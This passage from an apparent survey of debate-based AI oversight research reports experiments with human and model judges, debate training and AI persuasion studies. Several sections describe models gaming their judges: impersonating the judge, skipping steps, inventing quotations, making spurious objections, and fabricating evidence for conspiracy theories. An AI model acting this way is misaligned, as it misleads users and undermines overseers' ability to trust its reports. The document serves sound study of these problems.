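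Picking the best of 16 arguments is also a much weaker search than the best-of-4,096 selection that Sharma and colleagues used to find persuasive sycophantic answers. For GPT-4-Turbo, the gains levelled off after 16. AI judges also favoured longer arguments, and some debaters would have won by padding if the researchers had not limited argument length.

Finally, these models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and the researchers chose plausible wrong answers partly to reduce this. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with models that are willing to deceive.

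### What the quotes contribute

Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of the quotes separately, using AI judges. Without quotes, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy because the speakers could lie more easily. When debaters could submit only quotes and no arguments, accuracy was higher than with both, so the freedom to explain the evidence helped the debater with the wrong answer on balance.

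The quote checker is a very effective partial check. It tests every quotation, so inventing one doesn't help a debater as long as the judge ignores unverified quotes. Of 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes.

But the checker cannot detect omissions. A true quotation taken out of context contains no false claim, and neither does the clean log in Lang and colleagues' example of the failed installation. The consultants had the same checker as the debaters and could still mislead judges this way. An opponent who has read the story can supply the missing context. Without verified quotes, though, the opponent could only offer a competing account, and the judge could not tell which debater had made theirs up.

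Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to debates where speakers can present verified evidence. A short story suits such debates unusually well because both sides accept the text and a computer can search it instantly. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work as well when the evidence is a whole scientific literature, or when a model has information it cannot trace to a source.

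### Judges with strong opinions

People often have views about the questions they ask a chatbot, which they rarely have about an obscure science fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 34 who held mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 who doubted those beliefs. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o that had relevant sources and cited them. The researchers also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges.

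Before and after each session, the judge decided whether a claim was true. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before to 70.1% after in the 448 debates, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the 448 consultancies.

| Judges' beliefs about COVID-19 | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |

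Debate helped both groups by the same amount. Consultancy seemed to help the sceptics and harm the others, but Rahman and colleagues could not rule out that this difference was due to chance.

Their figures also show how much approval a false answer can win when no one argues against it. Correct consultants were more persuasive, winning over 75% of the judges who had started with the wrong answer, while incorrect consultants won over 51% of those who had started with the right one. But most judges had started out right, so the incorrect consultants had more people to mislead. Overall, correct consultants raised agreement with their answer from 62% to 84% of judges, and incorrect ones raised it from 39% to 63%.

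Judges' stated confidence also matched outcomes better after debate than after consultancy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the judge was right and 0 if wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

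Rahman and colleagues tested whether debaters who know their judge's background can exploit the judge's beliefs, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to do with gullible users. They used AI judges that imitated the human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew their background and 77.3% when they did not. Knowing the judge therefore gave the false side no overall advantage, though nobody had trained these debaters to use the information.

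### Debaters who only know more than the judge

In both of these experiments, the debaters had documents to draw on. Carro and colleagues instead used debaters, all copies of Claude Opus 4.5, that had no hidden text or quote checker. Their only advantage over the judges was a better general knowledge of science and technology. The researchers collected 507 human judgments across several experiments. Each participant judged one session and was not allowed to look anything up.

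In one debate, a debater correctly argued that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other claimed that the government had only funded research into them and had given up because they were not viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. A judge who has heard of Concorde can check this from memory without knowing anything about American aviation policy. Even when neither side can show a document, an opponent may help the judge by connecting an unfamiliar question to something the judge already knows.

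The main comparison used 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 19 judges switching from the wrong answer to the right one and four switching the other way. With consultancy, 16 judges switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the consultancy judges' average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than after debate.

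The gain from debate is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the 92 judges happened to start well below 50%. Another 232 participants read a debate alone before joining a group discussion. With them included, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of ten points instead of sixteen. That is still solid evidence that debate helped, but judges were still wrong about four times in ten. Judges who began with a false belief about the general topic did especially badly. In the main comparison, their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, but most of them still chose the wrong answer.

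Combining verdicts helped more than discussing them. The researchers grouped judges of the same debate into threes and counted their votes, weighted by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When people discussed a debate together, their accuracy stayed at about 62%, but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Carro and colleagues found less consistent benefits when weaker AI models judged the debates.

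### Debaters who use rhetoric

Carro and colleagues let the debaters argue in their own way, whereas Liu and colleagues deliberately added rhetoric to see whether it would mislead people. Liu's team turned four detective stories into debates about who was guilty, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both sides had the same facts and were told not to invent any. The judges had not read the stories, so they learned the facts from the debaters.

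The researchers wrote 4 plain debates and 64 in which one side used a technique meant to exploit a known bias. That side padded its arguments, used technical jargon, reasoned fallaciously or kept returning to its opening facts to anchor the judge's thinking. The correct and incorrect sides used each technique equally often, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

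Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half the verdicts would win about 59% if it used the rhetoric and about 41% if its opponent did. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself (the estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points), so the experiment shows that the mixture worked but not which techniques were responsible.

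Liu and colleagues first showed each debate to six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the rhetoric and none moved away. Otherwise, they wrote a new version. Ordinary jargon or padding may therefore have less effect than the rhetoric in these debates. But training on judges' verdicts would also favour whatever sways them, and could try far more variations than the researchers did.

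Judges were poor at recognising the rhetoric. They reported bias in 55% of debates that contained it and 49% of those that didn't. The 30% who correctly identified which side was using it chose that side less often than other judges did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Knowing about a technique beforehand did not protect judges against it.

A more serious problem for debate is that judges found the culprit only about 52% of the time, and did no better when nobody used the added rhetoric. The stories are puzzles that mislead their readers, and the researchers made the task harder by choosing the innocent suspect whom readers most often blamed. The experiment had no judges who worked unaided or with a consultant, so we can't tell whether debate helped. But having an opponent who pointed out flaws was clearly not enough to make the truth win.

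Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order. However, the order never changed within a story, and that side spoke first in two of the four stories, so those two may have been easier to judge.

What the judges paid attention to may matter more. In one story, a guest steals a diamond necklace and her pointed heels leave marks in the carpet. The other suspect is a colonel with large coat pockets. Of the judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence such as the marks, 29 of 34 were right, compared with only 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons, such as the colonel's opportunity to hide the necklace.

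### How much the evidence matters

Human judges did best where they could trust the evidence most.

| Experiment | Support for the debaters' claims | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotes from a hidden story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Citations from sources given to the debaters | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
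| Carro and colleagues, main comparison | The debaters' own knowledge | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues | Facts from the story, as the debaters told them | Not tested | Not tested | 52% |

The experiments also differed in their questions, models and judges, so the table cannot show that verification caused the different results. The test that removed only the quotes supports that explanation, but it used AI judges. Debate's advantage over consultancy is more consistent. In all three experiments that compared them, judges' final accuracy was about 9 or 10 points higher after debate, although the gap in Carro and colleagues' small groups could be due to chance.

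### When nobody assigns the answer

Consultancy resembles ordinary approval training in that one model tries to please a judge and nobody argues back. But the experimenters make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, so its accuracy figures are weak evidence of how often chatbot users end up believing something false. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and its users accept answers at the rates in Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, 84% for true answers and 63% for false ones. Only about 8% of the answers they accept would be false, mostly because the chatbot gives few false answers.

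Training depends instead on whether a true or a false answer to the same question wins more approval. In those consultancies, the true answer won by 21 points. This lead came from what the judges already believed, since correct and incorrect consultants each raised agreement with their answers by a little over 20 points.

One can use the same data to estimate when a false answer would win more approval. Correct consultants kept the agreement of 90% of the judges who already shared their view and won over 75% of the rest. For incorrect consultants, the figures were 81% and 51%. If these rates stayed the same on every question, and a share s of judges started with the right answer, the approval rates would be

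- for the true answer, 0.90s + 0.75(1 − s)
- for the false answer, 0.81(1 − s) + 0.51s.

On this estimate, a consultant would win more approval by defending the true answer unless s is below about 0.14, meaning that fewer than about one judge in seven already believed it, as would have been the case with Alex's astronomy in the 1400s. The threshold is rough because some of the rates come from fewer than 100 sessions.

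It also applies to a model that nobody had selected for persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues found that such selection helped incorrect consultants more than correct ones, so it would reduce the advantage of truthful answers and raise the threshold. Ordinary users may also be more trusting than these judges, who did not know whether the consultant was defending the right answer. But users can often look things up, and Carro and colleagues did not allow their participants to do so.

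None of the four experiments trained a model on its human judges' verdicts, so they show which arguments people approve of but not what a model would learn from that approval. They also offered only two answers, one of which was always correct, and did not allow "I don't know".

Assigning the answers also guarantees that one debater argues for the truth. If two models could pick their own answers, both might pick the same convincing error, and the judge would never hear the case against it. The same problem can arise when a rater compares two ordinary chatbot answers, because the comparison can reward the truth only if at least one answer contains it.

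## Debate experiments with weaker models as judges

Much of the research on debate uses a language model as the judge, because training takes more verdicts than people can easily give. The main results with human judges rest on only hundreds of verdicts each. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made about five million calls to language models for one set of debate experiments in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Researchers usually choose a judge weaker than the debaters, so that the gap between them resembles the gap between people and a system that knows more than they do.

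### What changes when a model is the judge

Model judges can agree with consultants too often. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was defending the right answer only half the time. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an earlier AI judge that agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time. Consultancy does badly with such a judge, which makes debate look good by comparison. But people may be no better, since the human judges in Rahman and colleagues' consultancies ended up agreeing with the consultant nearly three quarters of the time.

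Model judges also have more in common with the debaters than human judges do. They were trained on similar data, so they may share the debaters' blind spots. *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems* found some evidence that debaters do better when a similar model judges them. Models are also trained more on answering questions than on judging arguments, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that this makes debate look less useful than it could be.

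Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF but uses an AI model's verdicts in place of people's. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, point out that a company could naturally use its previous model to judge the next one. Experiments with weaker judges would then test the actual training setup, rather than use the weaker model as a stand-in for a person.

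### When the judge can see the evidence

Debate helped people most when the debaters could quote a story that the judges could not read. The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues included such tasks, along with questions on mathematics, science and logic where the judge had the same information as the debaters. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four models served as judges.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on both kinds of task. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, judges were also more accurate with debate than when answering unaided, except for Gemma 7B, the weakest judge. Every judge was most accurate when it could read the article itself.

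When nothing was hidden from the judges, debate mostly lost its advantage over having them answer alone. Debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate and had no clear effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro. It made Gemma 7B less accurate, perhaps because Gemma was too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also became less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself.

More persuasive debaters raised judge accuracy only slightly, and there was little sign of this effect when no information was hidden from the judge. *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems* reported similar results. The strong link that Khan and colleagues found between persuasiveness and accuracy may therefore depend on the debaters having evidence that the judge lacks.

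Kenton and colleagues also separately analyzed cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have given anyway, which resembles approval training more closely than assigning it an answer at random. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the consultant's own answer was right 84% of the time, and the judge was equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. A judge that always agreed with this consultant would be 84% accurate without catching a single error, so high accuracy doesn't show that a judge can tell true answers from false ones.

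This result shows that the judge's approval would have reinforced the consultant's existing mistakes. It does not show that a false answer wins as much approval as a true answer to the same question, because the consultant probably made its mistakes on harder questions. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge caught many more of the mistakes but also rejected correct answers somewhat more often.

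### Objections that the judge can check

Elasky and colleagues tested what a critic adds when the judge can see the whole problem. A model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended it. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether the solution was right and gave its reasons. A weaker model, the judge, then accepted or rejected the solution. The comparison condition, an open form of consultancy, had no critic.

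The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the correct verdict had done their own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking, consultancy and debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
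| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, false positives fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at distinguishing correct and incorrect solutions. Those judges also did less checking after a critique and tended to summarise it instead.

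Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a success and a failure. In the success, a program had to decide whether the sizes of all the branches of a tree with n points could add up to a given total, s. The program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the program would accept s = 3 when n = 3, although the minimum is 5. The judge worked through this case itself and rejected the program.

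In the failure, the critic correctly told the judge, gpt-oss-20B, that a program gave the wrong result for n = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that wrongly listed a special rule in the program for that case, and it confidently dismissed the objection.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the pairings where debate helped, removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. A second consultant could not replace a critic in the programming tests because it added advocacy but no independent check.

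Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the gain for the largest Qwen debater fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* also objected that the setup was not really adversarial debate, and its authors agreed. The critic could endorse the solution, and nobody had trained it to win. The results therefore show the value of a well-informed second opinion, but not whether truth beats an opponent that is rewarded for objecting.

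### Judges and debaters with opinions

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same kind of debate that had helped people with questions about science and technology. The table shows how often six of the judges chose the right answer when the researchers had not told them what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
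| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the models already gave the right answers without debate, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy and might lower it, whereas the human judges had started at 41% in the main comparison. A model weaker than the debaters can still be far more accurate on a subject than the person it represents, which is a serious problem for experiments on factual questions.

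Using more judges did not solve the problem. Copies of one model tended to follow the majority, whether or not it was right. Carro and colleagues told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true general belief about the topic and others a false one, then had them discuss the debate in groups of seven. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In groups that mixed different models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

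In most debate experiments, the debater with the false answer may believe it, or the one with the true answer may not. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues therefore measured what four models thought about 145 moral and other subjective questions before having them argue both sides. All four were more persuasive when defending the view they had expressed beforehand.

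This is weak evidence that honesty is persuasive. The questions had no ground truth, and the judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which usually chose the same side regardless of which debater argued for it. If the judge had picked up opinions similar to the debaters' in training, the debaters would win more often when arguing for their own views because the judge already agreed with them.

By contrast, GPT-5-chat generally preferred arguments against the writer's view when it rated the arguments themselves. It compared arguments that the same model had written for and against that model's own view, without knowing which was which. It rated them on relevance, clarity, use of evidence, and how strongly they attacked the other side, and the preference was strongest for relevance and clarity. No human assessed the debates or the arguments, so the experiment doesn't show which kind people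 would find more convincing.

Before some of the debates, the models could also choose which side to defend. When the researchers described a judge who would probably disagree with the models' own view, the models often switched to the judge's side, treating it as the easier one to win with. Without such a description, they rarely abandoned their own view.

### Training models to win debates

Arnesen and colleagues used a judge's verdicts to train Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate. The debates were about the same kind of hidden stories that Khan and colleagues used. They first trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies to make it harder to mislead. The debater then wrote several speeches for the same side of a question, and training made it favour those that left the judge more confident in that side. The training never used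 the correct answers.

After this training, judges were 4 percentage points more accurate when the model debated a copy of itself. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement. These results support the claim that arguments for true answers are more persuasive than arguments for false ones when there is an opponent, though the gain is modest.

The researchers also showed the judge speeches from two consultants, one for each answer, who had not seen each other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so debate's advantage came more from presenting a case for both answers than from rebuttals. But accuracy did not rise with the consultants' skill, so rebuttals may matter more as speakers become more persuasive.

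Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to defend, as in the earlier experiments with human judges, so the debaters could learn to argue better for a true answer but not to choose one.

### Training a model against its own critic

In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics and let it choose its answers. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The model in training began slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

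They compared three sources of reward:

- In the version without an opponent, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided eight times whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of votes in favour.
- In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. If the solution earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r.
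- In the version with verified answers, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. This shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

Without a critic, accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with verified answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between using no critic and using verified answers.

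The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points. In mathematics, developers could check the answers and stop training when accuracy peaked. Where nobody knows the right answers, they would see only approval, which would keep rising after accuracy had begun to fall.

Without a critic to oppose it, the model won approval by adopting an authoritative tone, skipping steps and declaring some problems flawed. It also wrote comments as though it were the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's analysis shrank from 3,000 words to 500 over training. With a critic, the model still took shortcuts but stopped impersonating the judge.

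Some of the difference could have come from slower training. The debate version used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions, so it may have taken longer to learn these tricks. The comparison also used only three training runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

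In another test from the experiment, the researchers told the model to give wrong answers. Training on the judge's verdicts overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy recovered to about its usual level. At that stage, it was easier for the model to win approval by solving the problem than by defending a deliberately wrong answer.

But persuasion carried over to new problems more easily. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded for correct answers improved much more on those problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller for a model rewarded by the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the same tricks fool the judge on every problem, while each problem may need different mathematics. If so, a model may first learn to answer correctly and still drift towards persuasion as training continues, because the same few tricks earn reward on every further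 problem.

Giving the judge a second solution did not help by itself. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions, as is normal in RLHF, than when it judged one solution at a time.

### What the critics learned

The critic had the same incentive to mislead as the model it was criticising. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The limit also stops the critic from fully explaining some errors, which take more than 150 words.

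Even with the limit, the critic learned to object to nearly everything. In most runs it was instructed to confirm correct solutions and mention only errors that mattered. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Some of its objections identified real gaps in the reasoning. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, which seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

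The critic became less honest when the judge was weaker. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver rebut the critic made the judge more reliable, and the model's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. But the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations, so the verdicts improved without the speakers becoming more honest.

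Kenton and colleagues also found it hard to train a critic to persuade the judge of the truth. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect the judge was too inconsistent or too resistant to changing its verdict.

Wells and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss, saw a more extreme version of the same problem. They trained a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. Its solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to make spurious objections in emphatic language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree in the first and attack in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues think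 their own result differed partly because Wells and colleagues used easier problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of these, so Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason.

### Whether the critic needs training

A critic not trained to win might avoid some of these tricks. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) tests this without retraining any model. For each of 28 programming, logic and formal-proof questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model acted as judge and estimated the chance that each solution was right. The researchers could then imitate training by picking the solutions the judge rated highest, the critiques that lowered its estimates most, or both.

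On the programming questions, picking the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect. Picking the most damaging critiques made no detectable further difference in any of the three subjects, though the sample may have been too small to reveal a modest effect. Replies from the solver helped with programming and logic but reduced accuracy on the formal proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

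One published example shows that a critique can persuade the judge even when part of it is wrong. A program used an incorrect formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network. The simplest case that exposes the error is three points in a row, starting from the middle one. The formula gives 6 moves, but the correct answer is 5, because the first move reaches one end and reaching the other takes four more on average. A weak critique also gave 6, and the judge put the chance that the program was right at 59%. A stronger critique correctly rejected the formula but gave the true figure as 4. The judge did not notice this mistake, and its estimate fell to zero.

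By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that critics that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than having no critic. The two results may be compatible, because thousands of training steps can teach a model a trick that a fixed critic always misses, while picking the best of a few dozen solutions to one question cannot. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation and plans to compare its method with full training.

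### When an opponent makes the true answer pay

Wells and colleagues found that the solutions improved even though the judge became less accurate. This is possible because a solver learns from the difference in approval between right and wrong solutions. Arcadia Alignment similarly notes that an imperfect judge can still improve a model if its verdicts are informative on average.

Suppose three quarters of the solutions are right, and without a critic the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The judge is correct 72.5% of the time, but a right solution is only 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one. If a harsh critic reduces these acceptance rates to 30% and 10%, the judge is correct only 45% of the time, but the gap doubles to 20 points.

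An opponent therefore favours the truth if its objections hurt false answers more than true ones. This is likely when the judge can check the objections, as with the impossible total in the tree problem, because checking can confirm a real counterexample and expose an invented one. If the judge cannot check them, a bluff may work equally well against true and false answers. Both might then earn 10%, so the solver would gain nothing by being right. If true answers are also harder to explain or sound less plausible, the opponent could make them less rewarding than false ones.

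Mathematics is a favourable case for debate because a judge can often check an objection with a calculation. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from plausible ones when a question is subjective or nothing settles the answer. They also leave for later work whether debate training reduces deception and sycophancy more generally. That matters because the same model played both parts in their experiment, so it learned to criticise solutions whether or not they were right while also learning to write solutions that would withstand criticism.

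## Experiments on persuasion without an opponent

Most chatbot users never hear anyone argue against the chatbot's answers. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, which also had no opponent, correct and incorrect consultants moved judges by similar amounts. Larger experiments test whether an AI arguing alone persuades people more easily of true claims than of false ones. In most of them, researchers assign the AI a position to defend and measure how far people move towards it, which is not quite the same as measuring approval of an answer the model chose for itself.

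### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran a ten-question quiz with 1,242 people. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid other participants for persuading them to choose a particular answer, which was wrong about half the time. For some quiz takers, the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a person. Quiz takers were warned that their partner might not be helpful and could not search the web. A follow-up used another model, DeepSeek v3, and a partly different set of questions.

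| Persuader | Accuracy of quiz takers working alone | Accuracy when the persuader defended the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader defended the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid people | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Quiz takers chose the right answer 82% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 45% of the time when Claude argued for that, a difference of 37 points. People working alone favored the right answer by 40 points, so the difference came from what people already knew, and Claude's arguments added nothing to it.

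Claude had more opportunities to mislead than to help, because most people would have been right without it. On balance, it corrected about 41% of the answers that people would have got wrong (12.2 of 29.8 points) and spoiled about 22% of those they would have got right (15.1 of 70.2 points). The difference may be because people who pick the right answer often know it, while people who pick the wrong one are often guessing and easier to persuade. This is a simpler explanation than an advantage for true arguments.

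Quiz takers also became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. Their willingness to follow Claude to a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, or 14 points from the first question to the last, with no clear fall when Claude was defending the right answer. Those who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time afterward, compared with 72.6% before. Catching a few errors from memory can therefore make a judge less likely to accept later ones. However, Claude was defending wrong answers half the time, and a chatbot that is usually right gives its users far fewer chances to catch errors.

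### Conspiracy theories that people were unsure about

Undecided people allow a fairer comparison because they don't already favor either side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans across four experiments to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. A separate fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false, so arguing against them nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

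The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. Average belief started at 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The standard GPT-4o produced almost the same result, with a rise of 11.9 and a fall of 12.9. However, very large changes were more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

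The participants also rated the AI, so this is one of the few persuasion experiments that measured approval directly. In the first experiment, they rated the AI's arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it defended the theory and 3.84 when it argued against the theory. They also said they learned more new information from the AI that defended the theory, and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after the misleading one.

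Costello and colleagues suggest this happened because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so an AI defending the theory affirmed their judgment, while one attacking it challenged them. The differences were modest, but they all favoured the AI defending the theory, which was usually the wrong side.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory reduced the share who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by at most about 9 points, which could be chance, even with models that had changed private beliefs a great deal. This may be because sharing a false claim can damage a person's reputation. A private thumbs-up doesn't carry that risk, so it probably resembles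 the private beliefs more than the public posts.

The misled participants could also change their minds again. At the end of the first experiment, another AI conversation rebutted the false claims, which had gone unopposed until then, and belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started.

### Misleading people with true facts

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed the standard GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a theory worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points. Arguing for a theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, about a third of the earlier effect.

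Part of the drop came from the model making no real attempt to defend the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In these, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. But even when the model did defend the theory, it had only 64% of its earlier effect. Having to be accurate therefore made the false side harder to argue, which is consistent with the reply about supporting falsehoods.

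Some of the effect remained even though only 6% of the model's claims for the theories were now clearly false, down from 23%. The model could still pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them. In each of the first three experiments, belief in the theory rose even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Checking each claim separately would reveal little, as with the clean installation log.

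The fourth experiment compared newer models, again with permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

Gemini lied the most in support of the theories and convinced people the least. The models differ in many other ways, so this only hints that extra lies add little. A fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored the instruction to mislead and usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Its developer's training had evidently made it stay truthful under this instruction, regardless of what people would have found persuasive.

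### More claims, fewer of them accurate

The largest experiments on the subject found that selecting for persuasiveness can reduce accuracy, even if false claims persuade no better than true ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The positions were opinions with no ground truth, so the researchers measured the accuracy of the supporting claims. An AI model with web search rated 466,769 of these claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

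About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most effective of eight instructions was to concentrate on facts and evidence. With it, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and their accuracy fell from 78% to 62%.

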